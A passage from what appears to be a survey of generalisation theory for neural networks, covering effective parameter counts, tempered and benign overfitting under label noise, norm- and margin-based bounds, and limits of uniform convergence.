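Curth and colleagues replace the parameter count with a measure of how strongly a prediction depends on individual training labels. All the models they examine predict with a weighted sum of the labels, s₁(x)y₁ + … + sₙ(x)yₙ. The effective number of parameters is n times the average of s₁(x)² + … + sₙ(x)² over a set of inputs. For a rule that averages the labels of the k nearest neighbours, it is n/k. When they average over new inputs and plot test error against this number, the double descent curve becomes the classical U-shape.

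In the 100-example case, the effective number averages 100 times the last column of the table: 102, 2,375, 2,500 and 11. By this count, the model with 1,000 features is by far the simplest of the four. But the count is just the noise part of the error in other units, so it can't explain why the noise part is small. Under this reply, the U-shaped curve still holds, but the number of weights is no longer the measure of complexity, which is the point at issue for capacity. The reply also doesn't yet cover the ReLU perceptron. When all the layers train, the weights s(x) have no such simple formula, and Curth and colleagues explicitly leave deep networks open.

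### Three kinds of overfitting

Wrong labels are the second problem for explanations based on capacity. One might expect a network that has fitted wrong labels to generalise very badly, and a capacity bound that ignores the labels can't measure how much damage they do.

In a two-class problem where a share q of all labels, less than half, is flipped at random, the clean test error is the probability that the network's answer on a new input differs from the true, unflipped label. As the number of training examples grows and the network fits all of them, the overfitting is benign if the clean test error goes to zero, tempered if it settles between zero and 50%, and catastrophic if it goes to 50%, the level of guessing. The nearest-neighbour rule is tempered because its clean test error goes to q, the probability that the label it copies is wrong.

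Mallinar and others, who introduced the term "tempered" in 2022, found this behaviour in a ReLU perceptron. The inputs were random points on a sphere in ten dimensions, and the true label was always +1. The clean test error was almost proportional to the share of wrong labels.

### Proofs for ReLU networks

*From Tempered to Benign Overfitting in ReLU Neural Networks* (Kornowski, Yehudai and Shamir, 2023) studies the same task and proves what happens at two extremes of the input dimension for networks with one hidden layer. The proofs build on a known result about gradient descent with very small steps and logistic loss (cross-entropy for two classes). Once the network fits all the examples, its weights move towards a stationary point of the problem of finding the smallest weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1.

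With inputs on a line segment, the overfitting is tempered. For any such stationary point and enough examples, the clean test error lies between constant multiples of q⁵ and √q. If the point is also a local minimum, the error is proportional to q. The proof of the second result locates the errors next to wrongly labelled examples. When such an example lies between two correctly labelled ones, the network's output rises in a straight line from −1 at the wrong example to +1 at the next one, so the network gives the wrong answer on half of that gap. More data make the gaps narrower but add wrong labels in the same proportion, so the total error stays the same.

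In high dimensions the overfitting is benign if q is below some constant and the weights are within a constant factor of the smallest possible. The clean test error then falls exponentially with the dimension. The biases push the output towards +1 everywhere, and a unit that corrects the output at one wrongly labelled example barely affects a fresh input, because two random directions in high dimensions are almost perpendicular. Fitting the data this way takes a sum of squared weights proportional to the number of wrong labels, whereas a network with small biases would need one proportional to the much larger number of right labels.

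Biases matter because, without them, a network with two hidden units that fits even one wrong label has a clean test error of at least 50%.

The high-dimensional theorem requires the dimension to exceed the square of the number of examples, multiplied by a constant and some logarithms. For MNIST's 60,000 images, that square is 3.6 billion, but each image has only 784 pixels. Kornowski and colleagues therefore ran experiments at intermediate dimensions, with 1,000 hidden units, 500 or 2,000 examples and 5% to 50% wrong labels. The behaviour shifted gradually from tempered to benign as the dimension grew relative to the number of examples, well before the theorem applies. Near 50% wrong labels, the error stayed clearly above zero even in the highest dimension they tried. Changing the width from 50 to 3,000 units made almost no difference to how well the networks tolerated wrong labels, so extra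 width does not always help, though it often does on real images. Gradient descent may not be essential either, because *Deep lifts* contains a tempered-type guarantee for networks drawn at random from those that fit the examples.

### Real images and fixed dimensions

*The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* (2025) compares fully-connected and convolutional networks trained on clean labels with the same networks trained on partly wrong labels. In very wide networks, the hidden units represented the inputs in nearly the same way in both cases, so most of the harm from wrong labels must arise in the output layer.

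Architecture also seems to matter. *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026) reports experiments in which networks learned from CIFAR-10 photographs of cats and dogs mixed with randomly labelled automobiles. Smaller networks did best on cats and dogs at some point before they had fitted the automobiles, and then got worse. Existing theory for shallow networks that adapt their hidden units predicts this decline. Large, deep convolutional and residual networks (residual networks have connections that skip layers) showed essentially no decline. Fitting wrong labels may well harm generalisation in a simple perceptron in a way that the most successful architectures avoid.

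Kornowski and colleagues had left open what happens in a fixed dimension above one. Park, Blöbaum and Kasiviswanathan (2025), in *Benign Overfitting of Two-Layer ReLU Networks in Fixed Dimension through Localized Initialization*, proved that overfitting can be benign there, for squared loss and inputs spread evenly over a sphere. Their proof requires specially prepared starting weights. A small share of the hidden units start with ordinary random weights and learn the true function. Each of the others is at first active only on a tiny cap of the sphere, which shrinks as the number of training examples grows. These units fit the noise with spikes so narrow that new inputs rarely land on one. Nobody starts a network for MNIST this way, so the theorem shows that benign overfitting is possible in a fixed dimension, but not whether it is usual.

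Park and colleagues show that, whenever overfitting of this kind is benign, the network's average squared distance from the true function is close to σ², the variance of the label noise, on the training inputs and close to zero on new ones. An explanation therefore has to allow for the network's distance from the true function on the training inputs being unrepresentative of its distance elsewhere.

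The spikes also conflict with the idea that training simply prefers smooth functions. In *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces*, Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues (2026) measure smoothness by a norm that adds up the sizes of a function and its derivatives. They study functions that fit noisy data exactly and whose norm is within a constant factor of the smallest possible. In a fixed dimension, and for a certain range of such norms, the error of every such function exceeds the best achievable by at least a fixed amount, no matter how many examples there are. A smooth function that passes through a wrong value can't return to the right one at once, so it is also wrong near that example, much as on the line segment. The fixed amount may be small, and it can depend on how one measures error. Karhadkar and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Joshi and others that overfitting in ReLU networks with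 one input and the smallest possible weights is tempered in absolute error and catastrophic in squared error.

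## Measuring weights by size: norms and margins

Some networks that fit a training set need much larger weights than others, so the size of the weights can distinguish two networks of the same shape. As in least squares, this size need not grow with the network's width. Peter Bartlett wrote in the title of a 1996 paper that the size of the weights matters more for good generalisation than the size of the network.

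A linear classifier shows how size can take the place of number. Suppose that all n training inputs have length 1 (the length of a list of numbers is the square root of the sum of their squares), and consider all functions w·x whose coefficients w have length at most B. For any series of coin tosses, the function that agrees best with them has a w pointing in the same direction as σ₁x₁ + … + σₙxₙ. The Rademacher complexity is therefore B/n times the average length of this sum. The sum is a random walk of n steps of length 1, which on average ends at most √n from its start, so

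R ≤ B/√n.

The number of coefficients has dropped out. It could be 784 or a billion.

### Margins

For a classifier, B means nothing by itself, because dividing w by 1,000 makes B a thousand times smaller without changing any answer. But it also shrinks the margins. The margin of an example is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. If the classifier gives only one score and its sign is the answer, the margin is the size of that score, counted as negative when the sign is wrong.

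Margins enter the guarantee through a substitute for the error count. The error count jumps from 1 to 0 as the margin becomes positive. The substitute, called the ramp loss, falls in a straight line from 1 at margin 0 to 0 at a chosen margin γ. Its slope, 1/γ, multiplies the complexity. With probability at least 1 − δ, the linear classifier satisfies

test error ≤ (share of training examples with margin below γ) + 2B/(γ√n) + 3·√(ln(2/δ) / 2n).

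With 60,000 images, B = 10, γ = 1 and 95% confidence, the last two terms add up to 9.8 percentage points. The VC bound for a linear classifier on MNIST was 79 points. We have to fix B and γ in advance, but with a ranking of the kind Vapnik proposed, we can choose them afterwards by adding a small term to the bound.

*Explaining generalization in deep learning* points out that a bound with γ but no norm would be invalid, because scaling up the weights can make the margins arbitrarily large. Using a norm without γ is also inadequate, because cross-entropy on a fitted training set reaches zero only if the scores go to infinity, so the weights keep growing for as long as training continues. In *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning*, Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2017) conclude that the norm of such a network mostly reflects how long it was trained, so they compare norms divided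 by margins instead. For γ they use the margin that 95% of the training examples exceed, since the smallest margin depends too much on one odd example.

### The rescaling symmetry

In a ReLU network, very different weights can compute the same function. For example, a hidden unit with incoming weights 3 and −4, bias 2 and outgoing weight 0.5 adds 0.5·max(0, 3 − 4 + 2) = 0.5 to the output on the input (1, 1). If we multiply the incoming weights and the bias by 10 and divide the outgoing weight by 10, the unit adds 0.05·max(0, 30 − 40 + 20), which is again 0.5. The unit's contribution stays the same for every input and every positive factor c, because max(0, cz) = c·max(0, z). But the sum of the squared weights, which weight decay penalises, rises from 29.25 to about 2,900.

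The path norm stays the same under this change. It is computed by multiplying the absolute values of the weights along each path from an input to an output and adding up the products. A bias counts as the weight of an extra input that is always 1. The unit above contributes 1.5 + 2 + 1 = 4.5 before and after, because every path through it uses one incoming and one outgoing weight, so the factor cancels. The MNIST network has about two billion paths from pixels to outputs, but computing the norm doesn't require listing them. Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2023), in *A path-norm toolkit for modern networks*, prove that a single pass through the network is enough to compute it for a wide range of ReLU networks. For a ReLU perceptron, one replaces every weight by its absolute value, feeds in an image of ones and adds up the outputs.

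The spectral norm of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a list of numbers. Multiplying the layers' spectral norms gives a measure for the whole network. Rescaling all the units in a layer by the same factor leaves this product unchanged, but rescaling only one can change it. Suppose two hidden units each copy one of two inputs, and the output adds them up. The two layers have spectral norms 1 and √2, so the product is about 1.41. Rescaling one of the hidden units by 10 raises the product to about 10, while the path norm remains 2.

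Such products can also be large even when the network always outputs 0. If one hidden unit has an incoming weight of 1,000 and an outgoing weight of 0, and another has the reverse, the product is a million but the path norm is 0. For a network with one output, the path norm is the smallest product that rescaling can achieve when each layer is measured by the largest sum of absolute incoming weights at any of its units. *The Mathematical Theory of Double Descent as Shrinkage, not Overfitting* (2025) treats this relation as evidence for the path norm.

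Rescaling affects gradient descent even though it leaves the network's function unchanged. In the rescaled unit, the incoming weights are ten times as large but their gradient is only a tenth as large, so the next step produces a different function than it would have without rescaling. Neyshabur and others designed a variant called Path-SGD, whose steps do not depend on the scaling, and reported that it generalised better than ordinary gradient descent.

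### The spectrally normalised margin bound

The best-known guarantee of this kind for deep networks comes from Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*. With probability at least 1 − δ, every network with L layers and every γ satisfy

test error ≤ (share of training examples with margin at most γ) + Õ( ‖X‖·C·ln m / (γn) + √(ln(1/δ)/n) ),

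C = s₁·s₂·…·s_L · [ (b₁/s₁)^(2/3) + … + (b_L/s_L)^(2/3) ]^(3/2).

The symbols have the following meanings:

- ‖X‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared lengths of all training inputs. If they have length 1, ‖X‖/n is 1/√n.
- sᵢ is the spectral norm of layer i. A ReLU never increases the distance between two signals, so the product of the sᵢ limits how much the whole network can magnify a difference between two inputs.
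- bᵢ is the distance of layer i from a reference matrix fixed before the data are seen. It adds up, over the units of the layer, the length of the difference between the unit's incoming weights and those in the reference. The reference can be zero or the random starting weights.
- m is the largest number of units in any layer, or the number of inputs if that is larger.
- Õ hides a constant and further logarithms.

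The product over layers comes from approximating infinitely many networks by a finite list. The proof lists enough matrices for each layer that every permitted matrix has a close substitute. If the substitute in layer i changes the layer's output by εᵢ, the later layers can magnify this change by up to sᵢ₊₁·…·s_L, so the list for layer i must be correspondingly finer. It must be finer still because the earlier layers can magnify the signals that reach layer i by up to s₁·…·sᵢ₋₁. The logarithm of the list's length grows with the square of the product of bᵢ and these two factors. The two factors multiply to the product of all the spectral norms divided by sᵢ, which gives the ratio bᵢ/sᵢ. The powers 2/3 and 3/2 come from dividing the permitted error optimally among the layers. The combined list then takes the place of the K functions in the union bound.

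Bartlett and colleagues also prove that a bound based only on the spectral norms cannot avoid their product. The class of networks whose spectral norms multiply to at most r has Rademacher complexity at least of order r‖X‖/n.

The choice of reference greatly affects the bound for the 784-512-512-10 network. A common method draws the starting weights at random with variance 2 divided by the number of the unit's inputs. The three spectral norms are then about 2.6, 2.8 and 1.6, and their product is about 12. With zero as the reference, the factor in square brackets is about 820, and for 60,000 images of length 1, ‖X‖·C/n is about 39. Even before training, margins would therefore have to be well above 39 for the bound to be useful. With the starting weights as the reference, every bᵢ starts at zero and depends only on how the weights move during training.

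### Random labels and wide networks

Bartlett and colleagues tested their measure on a version of the convolutional network AlexNet, trained on CIFAR-10 with true and with random labels. The plain margins looked similar, but after division by ‖X‖·C/n they were clearly smaller for random labels. The product of spectral norms kept rising during training after the generalisation gap had levelled off, whereas the normalised margins settled. Neyshabur and colleagues found the same contrast between true and random labels in 2017 with another convolutional network. They divided four norms by the margin, and all four results were larger for random labels. The difference increased with the number of training examples, as one would expect if each random label has to be fitted separately. In 2018, Neyshabur and colleagues confirmed the difference for ReLU perceptrons trained on the house numbers of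 SVHN, using a measure of their own.

Unlike the VC dimension, norms take different values for the same network fitted to true and to random labels. They account less well for the effect of width. In 2017 Neyshabur and colleagues trained perceptrons with one hidden layer on MNIST and found that 32 hidden units were enough to fit the training data. Test error kept falling as units were added beyond that, but the product of the layers' lengths (each the square root of a layer's sum of squared weights) and the path norm fell only up to 128 units and then rose. A path norm computed from squared weights kept falling, but its guarantee includes the number of hidden units as a factor, which more than cancels the decrease.

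In the 2018 experiments, the length of the hidden-layer weights grew with width mainly because the length of the random starting weights did. The distance that training moved them shrank as width increased. A unit's final incoming weights were almost perpendicular to its starting weights in narrow networks and almost parallel to them in wide ones. A very wide random layer already contains most of the features that the output layer needs, so its weights need to change less during training.

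Neyshabur and colleagues built their 2018 bound on this observation. Let U be the hidden-layer weights, U₀ their starting values, V the output weights, k the number of classes and h the number of hidden units. Apart from constants and logarithms, the bound is

gap ≤ √k·‖V‖·(‖U − U₀‖·‖X‖ + ‖U₀X‖) / (γn) + √(h/n),

where ‖·‖ is again the root of the sum of squares. Of all the bounds they compared on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, this was the only one that fell with width throughout. The earlier norm-based bounds fell at first and then rose steeply.

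The bounds are too large to guarantee anything. Neyshabur and colleagues write them in the form √(capacity/n), where n is the number of training examples, and acknowledge that their capacity measure is still much larger than n. The bound on the gap is therefore well above 100 percentage points. Even the term √(h/n), which they suspect is a by-product of the proof, comes to 81 points for 32,768 units and 50,000 images. They defend the bound as a way to compare networks of different sizes. That is a reasonable use, but a quantity can fall along with the test error without causing it to fall. Norm-based bounds can also grow with the number of training examples.

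*The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) notes that such a bound requires the norms of the trained weights, which no one can yet calculate before training. Bartlett and colleagues' theorem covers any network with large normalised margins, but leaves open why gradient descent should find one.

### Bounds with the path norm

Early norm-based bounds weakened quickly as depth increased. Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2015), in *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks*, obtained a path-norm bound that did not depend on width but doubled with every layer, which is a factor of about a million for 20 layers. Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017), in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, used products of layer norms instead and replaced the doubling with the square root of the depth, about 4.5 for 20 layers. Barron and Klusowski obtained the same square-root dependence for the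 path norm in 2019, and Gonon and colleagues extended their result to networks with biases, several outputs and connections that skip layers.

Their formula is explicit enough to apply to the MNIST network. With pixel values between 0 and 1 and 60,000 images, the bound on the expected test error is the share of training images with margin at most γ, plus 0.12 times the path norm divided by γ. The bound is useful only if the path norm is less than about eight times γ. With the random starting weights described above, the path norm is already about 206,000.

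Gonon and colleagues evaluated the bound on ResNet18, an 18-layer convolutional network trained on more than a million photographs. The path norm would have to be around 10 for the bound to be useful, but it was 1.3 × 10³⁰. Removing most of the weights with a standard pruning method reduced it to about 10¹⁷. The path norm is so large partly because it adds up all paths as if every unit were switched on at once and no two paths cancelled out.

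A bound can also be independent of network size and still require too many examples to be useful. *Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks* (2023) studies a class of functions with weights of norm at most B. Learning this class to accuracy ε takes roughly 2^(B²/ε²) examples, whatever the network's size. For B = 1 and ε = 0.1, that is about 10³⁰ examples.

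The first encouraging values for wide perceptrons are recent. Lei and Xie (2026), in *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, combine the path norm with the distance from the starting weights. For a network with one hidden layer and one output, where unit j has incoming weights wⱼ, starting weights wⱼ⁰ and outgoing weight vⱼ, their measure is

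κ = |v₁|·‖w₁ − w₁⁰‖ + … + |v_h|·‖w_h − w_h⁰‖.

The bound has one term, κ‖X‖/n, for how far the hidden units move, and another for what the output layer could fit if they stayed at their initial weights. The width itself appears only inside a logarithm.

Lei and Xie trained ReLU networks to tell ones from sevens on 13,007 MNIST images and aeroplanes from cars on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. The widest network had 262,144 hidden units and about 268 million weights. With all constants included, their bound on the gap stayed below 1 at every width on both tasks, which none of the earlier bounds did.

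This is real progress, but the tasks are easy and a bound below 1 is a low standard. With two classes, guessing is wrong half the time, so such a bound may not guarantee better results than guessing. Training stopped once the training error fell below 0.1, or after 20 passes through the MNIST images and 50 through the CIFAR-10 images. The bound was therefore not tested on networks trained until they interpolate, whose weights would probably have moved further. The theorem also covers only networks with one hidden layer.

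### Norms of functions

Many settings of the weights compute the same function, so one can also define a norm for the function itself. By the rescaling symmetry, every hidden unit can have incoming weights of length 1 if its outgoing weight is multiplied by their original length. The variation norm of a function is the smallest sum of absolute outgoing weights with which such units can produce it, using any number of units, even infinitely many. The functions for which this norm is finite form a variation space, also called a Barron space after the statistician Andrew Barron. *Shallow ReLU$^s$ Networks in $L^p$-Type and Sobolev Spaces* (2026) describes the path norm as the counterpart of this norm for the weights of a finite network.

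For a single input x, if biases are not counted, the norm is the sum of the sizes of the changes in slope. The slope of the tent max(0, x) − 2·max(0, x − 1) + max(0, x − 2) changes by 1, −2 and 1, so its norm is 4. Fitting labels that alternate between 0 and 1 at n successive whole numbers requires a zigzag with a norm of about 2n. If all the labels are equal, a constant function fits them, and the norm does not grow with n. Width alone does not change the norm, since a hundred copies of a unit, each with a hundredth of the outgoing weight, have the same total norm as the original.

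Barron's own definition, from 1993, used frequencies. One writes f as a sum of waves, multiplies the strength of each wave by a penalty that grows with its frequency ξ, and adds up the results:

‖f‖ = ∫ (1 + |ξ|)ˢ · |F(ξ)| dξ,

where F is the Fourier transform of f, which gives the strength of each wave, and s > 0 sets how heavily high frequencies count. This is the spectral Barron norm. Ma and Yang (2026), in *Minimax rates for learning spectral Barron functions by deep ReLU neural networks*, determined how fast one can learn functions of d inputs whose norm is at most 1 from n noisy examples. The minimax rate is the error of the best possible method on the function that is hardest for it. For squared error, and up to logarithms, it is

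n^(−(d+2s)/(2d+2s)),

compared with n^(−2s/(2s+d)) for ordinary Sobolev functions with s derivatives. With 784 inputs and s = 1, halving the error takes about four times as many examples for the Barron functions. For the Sobolev functions it takes about 10¹¹⁸ times as many. The second figure is an instance of the curse of dimensionality, and Barron functions largely escape it.

They escape it because the class is small. A function of 784 inputs is guaranteed to have a finite norm for s = 1 if it has somewhat more than 393 derivatives, in a suitable average sense. Some much rougher functions also have a finite norm, but the theorem does not show that any good rule for reading digits does, let alone a norm of at most 1.

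Ma and Yang prove that deep ReLU networks can attain the rate, but the networks in the proof are unlike those people train. Each network approximates the function by a limited number of waves, and each wave by a small subnetwork. With S non-zero weights, the squared approximation error is about S^(−1−2s/d), while the error from noise is about S/n. Balancing the two gives S ≈ n^(d/(2d+2s)), which for 784 inputs is close to √n. For 60,000 examples that means about 245 non-zero weights, ignoring constants and logarithms, whereas the MNIST network has 669,706. The proof therefore controls the error in the classical way, by keeping the network small, and does not address interpolation.

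The estimator in the theorem is also the exact minimiser of the squared training error over all such sparse networks. Nobody knows whether gradient descent finds it, and ordinary training is not designed to produce sparse weights. *Shallow ReLU$^s$ Networks in $L^p$-Type and Sobolev Spaces* comes closer to practice by penalising the path norm instead of limiting the number of weights, but its rates also apply to an exact minimiser, which it assumes exists.

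The lower bound in the minimax theorem does apply to gradient descent, because no method can beat the rate on every function in the class. But the bound concerns only the hardest function for each method, and a trained network may do much better on an easier one. The theorem also allows a trained network to do much worse than the ideal estimator.

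## Guarantees that cover many networks at once, and their limits

A bound that is far too large can still follow the trend in test error, for instance by falling as the training set grows. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter found that norm-based bounds can fail to do even this.

They trained ReLU perceptrons of depth 5, with 1,024 units per layer, on MNIST training sets of different sizes, using one image per step of gradient descent. To make the networks comparable, they stopped training once 99% of the images had a margin of at least 10. With n training images, the test error fell as n^(−0.43). The distance of the weights from their starting values grew at least as fast as n^0.4, and the product of the spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to n. Both quantities enter the spectrally normalised margin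 bound and a close relative of it, and these bounds grew at least as fast as n^0.68. Multiplying the number of images by 16 thus cut the test error by a factor of about 3.3 but raised the bounds by a factor of at least 6.6. Bounds based on the number of weights, by contrast, fall as 1/√n.

The bounds behaved better with larger batches, so the growth is not universal. The growth could arise because margins near the training images are unrepresentative of margins elsewhere, but *Explaining generalization in deep learning* reports no strong evidence for this.

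### Keeping only the networks that training produces

Nagarajan and Kolter suspected that the problem was uniform convergence, the method behind all these bounds, rather than the choice of norm. A uniform convergence bound has to hold for every function in a set, so an obvious way to improve it is to shrink the set. Norm-based bounds do this by excluding networks with large weights. One could go further and exclude every network that training would never produce from the given source of data.

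Their theorem concerns the smallest set that still gives a guarantee. Fix the training procedure, including its random starting weights, and proceed as follows:

1. Choose a collection 𝒮 of possible training sets of size n, such that a random draw falls into it with probability at least 1 − δ.
2. Let H contain the functions that training produces from the sets in 𝒮, and no others.
3. Over every h in H and every S in 𝒮, find the largest difference between the test error of h and its error on S.

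The tightest uniform bound is the smallest value that any choice of 𝒮 gives. It is two-sided because it includes differences in both directions, with the test error either above or below the error on S.

Step 3 compares every function with every training set in the collection, including those it was not trained on. A function with a test error of 1% gets about 1% of the examples wrong in nearly all of these sets, but it may fail completely on a few. Step 1 lets us leave out some training sets, but they must be the same ones for all functions. If each function fails on a different set, leaving out a small share of the sets does not remove the problem.

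### The altered training set

Nagarajan and Kolter proved that this happens with a linear classifier trained on n examples. Each input has a signal part and a noise part. The signal part is 2y·u, where y is the label, +1 or −1, and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The noise part consists of D independent, normally distributed numbers, each with variance 32/D, where D is much larger than n. All weights start at zero, and each training example adds y times its input to them. After training, the signal weights are 2n·u, and the noise weights are the sum of each training example's noise times its label.

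The score times the correct label is positive when the answer is right. Its approximate values are:

| Input | From the signal | From the noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New example | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Training example | 4 | 32 | 36 |
| Training example with its noise part negated | 4 | −32 | −28 |

The 32 comes from the noise weights containing each training example's own noise, whose squared length is about 32. A new example's noise is unrelated to the weights and contributes a random amount with standard deviation 32·√(n/D). If D is 1,000 times n, this standard deviation is about 1, and the classifier gets only about one new example in 25,000 wrong. But it gets every example wrong in the altered set, where the noise parts have the opposite sign and the labels are still correct.

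Normal noise is symmetric around zero, so the altered set S′ is as likely a draw as the original S. If δ is at most 1/4, a random S falls outside 𝒮 with probability at most 1/4, and the same holds for S′, so both are in 𝒮 with probability at least 1/2. In almost all of these cases, the function trained on S has a test error below a small ε and gets all of S′ wrong. Step 3 includes the pair of this function and S′, and the difference between the function's test error and its error on S′ is at least 1 − ε. This holds for every choice of 𝒮, so every two-sided uniform bound is nearly vacuous.

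Here the bound fails even if every function in H has a test error below ε, whereas in the random-label argument the class contained networks that generalise badly. Giving each function its own bound, as the norm-based guarantees do, also fails, because almost every function has its own bad set. In this example, the usual margin bound for linear classifiers is roughly 200 percentage points whatever the size of the training set, because the length of the weights grows as √n while the margins stay near 36.

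### Two spheres

Nagarajan and Kolter relied on an experiment for a ReLU perceptron. The inputs were spread evenly over two spheres centred on the origin in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1, and the network had to tell which sphere a point was on. It had one hidden layer of 100,000 units. Its test error fell roughly as 1/√n as the number of training examples, n, grew from 4,096 to 65,536.

To alter the training set, they moved each point straight inwards or outwards to the other sphere and gave it that sphere's label. The network misclassified all of these points, even when there were about 60,000. *Uniform Convergence, Adversarial Spheres and a Simple Remedy* (2021) treats it as crucial that this move leaves the distribution of the data unchanged. The altered set is then as likely as the original, and the rest of the argument follows as before.

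Each altered point is only 0.1 away from a training point, while two random points on these spheres are typically about 1.5 apart. The decision boundary can therefore bend the wrong way next to every training point and almost never affect a new one. Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that stochastic gradient descent on overparameterised networks generally finds functions like this, simple on a large scale but with many microscopic fluctuations that depend on the training set.

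This remains a conjecture for ordinary tasks. The argument needs a way to turn a training set into an equally likely one that the network gets wrong. The sphere task was designed to allow this, but there is no obvious way to do it with handwritten digits. The result also leaves open what happens when training includes explicit regularisation such as weight decay. *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (2026) therefore overstates the result when it says Nagarajan and Kolter proved that any uniform bound over a fixed set is vacuous in deep learning. It also gives the wrong reason, that such sets contain networks that memorise noise.

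### Which premise to give up

Critics have questioned all three of the theorem's assumptions: that the bound is two-sided, that the set of functions does not depend on the training set, and that this set contains the learned function itself.

Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro (2020), in *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning*, point out that the proof depends on a function whose test error is much lower than its error on some sample. This case is harmless, because a guarantee only needs to rule out the opposite. No similar theorem can exist for one-sided bounds, which limit only how far test error exceeds sample error. If training reliably gives a low test error, the set of all functions with low test error automatically satisfies such a bound. This set explains nothing, since defining it requires knowing the test errors, but a one-sided proof might find a better one. Nagarajan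 and Kolter acknowledge this restriction but reply that existing proofs bound both directions. They show that this is true even of PAC-Bayes bounds, which average over many networks and usually look one-sided. *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds* (2020) objects that a failure of this kind does not tell us which tools can guarantee accurate predictions.

Zhou and colleagues then let the set covered by the guarantee vary with the training set. They study linear regression with a few relevant features and an unlimited number of irrelevant ones, each with a tiny variance. The labels contain noise of variance σ². Among the fits that match every noisy label exactly, the one with the smallest coefficients has an expected squared error that approaches σ², the lowest possible, as the number of examples grows.

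Changing the sign of every irrelevant feature gives an equally likely training set. If there are no relevant features, a function that fits the altered set predicts −y for each original example with label y. Its squared error on the original set is the average of (2y)², or 4σ², but its error on new data is close to σ². The two-sided bound is therefore at least 3σ², which is too large to show that the method works.

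But that function does not interpolate the original training set. Zhou and colleagues therefore consider only functions that fit the training examples exactly and whose norm is at most α times the smallest possible. The guarantee needs both conditions. In the limit, the worst expected error among these functions is exactly α²σ², so a norm 10% above the minimum raises the expected error by at most 21%.

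Uniform convergence among functions with zero training error is standard in classical theory and goes back to Leslie Valiant's work in 1984. Noisy labels require a bound with exact constants, but an earlier general bound contained the factor 200,000·(log n)³. *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (Koehler, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) extended the approach to arbitrary sets of linear functions, using a geometric measure called Gaussian width. Its proof requires linear regression with normally distributed inputs, so it does not cover a ReLU perceptron whose hidden units learn.

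Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, accept a two-sided bound over a fixed set, but reject the premise that the set must contain the learned function h. They apply the bound to a nearby substitute q and split the generalisation gap into three parts:

gap of h = (test error of h − test error of q) + (gap of q) + (training error of q − training error of h)

Uniform convergence has to control only the middle part. For linear regression, q is the function that the same method would have learned from labels without noise.

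They also construct an example in which q is random. The inputs are strings of 40 bits, and the label depends on whether more than 20 of them are ones. The classifier is right everywhere except on the opposites of its 1,000 training inputs, which are the same strings with every bit flipped (if an opposite is also a training input, the classifier gets it right). Its test error is below one in a billion, but it gets the whole set of opposites wrong, so uniform convergence fails. To obtain the substitute, they replace the first 20 bits of every training input with random bits. The substitute has the same expected test error, but its expected error on the opposites is only about one in a million. Their formula then bounds the original classifier's expected gap at about 0.7 percentage points.

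It is hard to choose how much the substitute should forget. If it forgets the whole training set, uniform convergence holds trivially, but the substitute's expected training error equals the test error we wanted to bound. For a trained ReLU perceptron, someone would have to find information that can be forgotten without spoiling the fit, and prove that forgetting it removes the microscopic fluctuations. Negrea and colleagues describe their method as separating the part of generalisation that uniform convergence explains from the part it does not.

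### No formula is tight for every case

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) prove a limit on generalisation bounds that applies however a bound is proved. They consider any formula that computes an upper bound on the test error from the training set and the learned function. The formula may also use the class of functions, but not held-out data. A bound is tight if it is close to the test error with high probability, and uniformly tight if this holds for every training algorithm and every source of data.

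They call a setting overparameterised if no algorithm can learn all the sources under consideration from n examples. This condition holds if the network's VC dimension d is at least 2n and any labelling is possible. It differs from having more weights than examples.

The proof starts with d inputs that the network shatters. A source draws from them with equal probability and labels them by some fixed rule. Suppose training returns a function h that fits all n examples. There are two possibilities:

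- The function h is the true rule, and the algorithm happens to favour it. The test error is 0.
- The function h has nothing to do with the true labels of the unseen inputs. As in the no-free-lunch argument, its test error is then about 25% or more if n is at most d/2.

The training set and h can be identical in both cases, so a formula that uses only these must give the same answer in both. In one case, that answer is off by at least 12.5 percentage points.

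In general, the unavoidable error is about (d − n)/4d, where d is the number of points the network can shatter and n is the number of training examples. The two-class MNIST network can shatter at least 266,560 points, so with 60,000 examples the error is at least 19 percentage points. If a formula works for algorithms that favour the true rule, it must fail on about half of all combinations of labelling and interpolating algorithm.

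Gastpar and colleagues think the theorem covers VC bounds, Rademacher bounds and bounds based on spectral or path norms, though they acknowledge that others may disagree. The inputs can even be ordinary photographs, as long as nothing is assumed about how the labels relate to them. But most of the labellings in the proof look random, so the theorem does not show that any particular bound is loose for gradient descent on correctly labelled digits.

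### Learning well and being able to tell

If the formula may also use a complete description of the training algorithm, an algorithm that ignores the data and always returns the same function is easy to assess, because Hoeffding's inequality applies to its training error. Gastpar and colleagues found a trade-off for algorithms that learn.

Their example uses parity functions, which check whether the number of ones among certain bits of a d-bit input is odd. Two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs. With n examples, where n is less than d, many parity functions fit, so the algorithm needs a way to choose among them. Suppose it chooses from a certain family of 2ⁿ parity functions (with a suitable algebraic structure) whenever a member fits. If the true function is in the family, the algorithm often finds it and has a test error of 0. If the true function is outside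 the family, a member may still fit, and the test error is then 50%. Often, even someone who knows the algorithm cannot tell from the training set which case has occurred.

Gastpar and colleagues prove that for any method of estimating test error from the training data, there is some parity rule for which the estimate is off by 25 percentage points or more at least 14% of the time. For a similar task with 11 labels, there is some rule for which the estimate is off by at least 45 points more than 40% of the time. So when an algorithm does well because it favours certain rules, the training data are not always enough to confirm that it did well.

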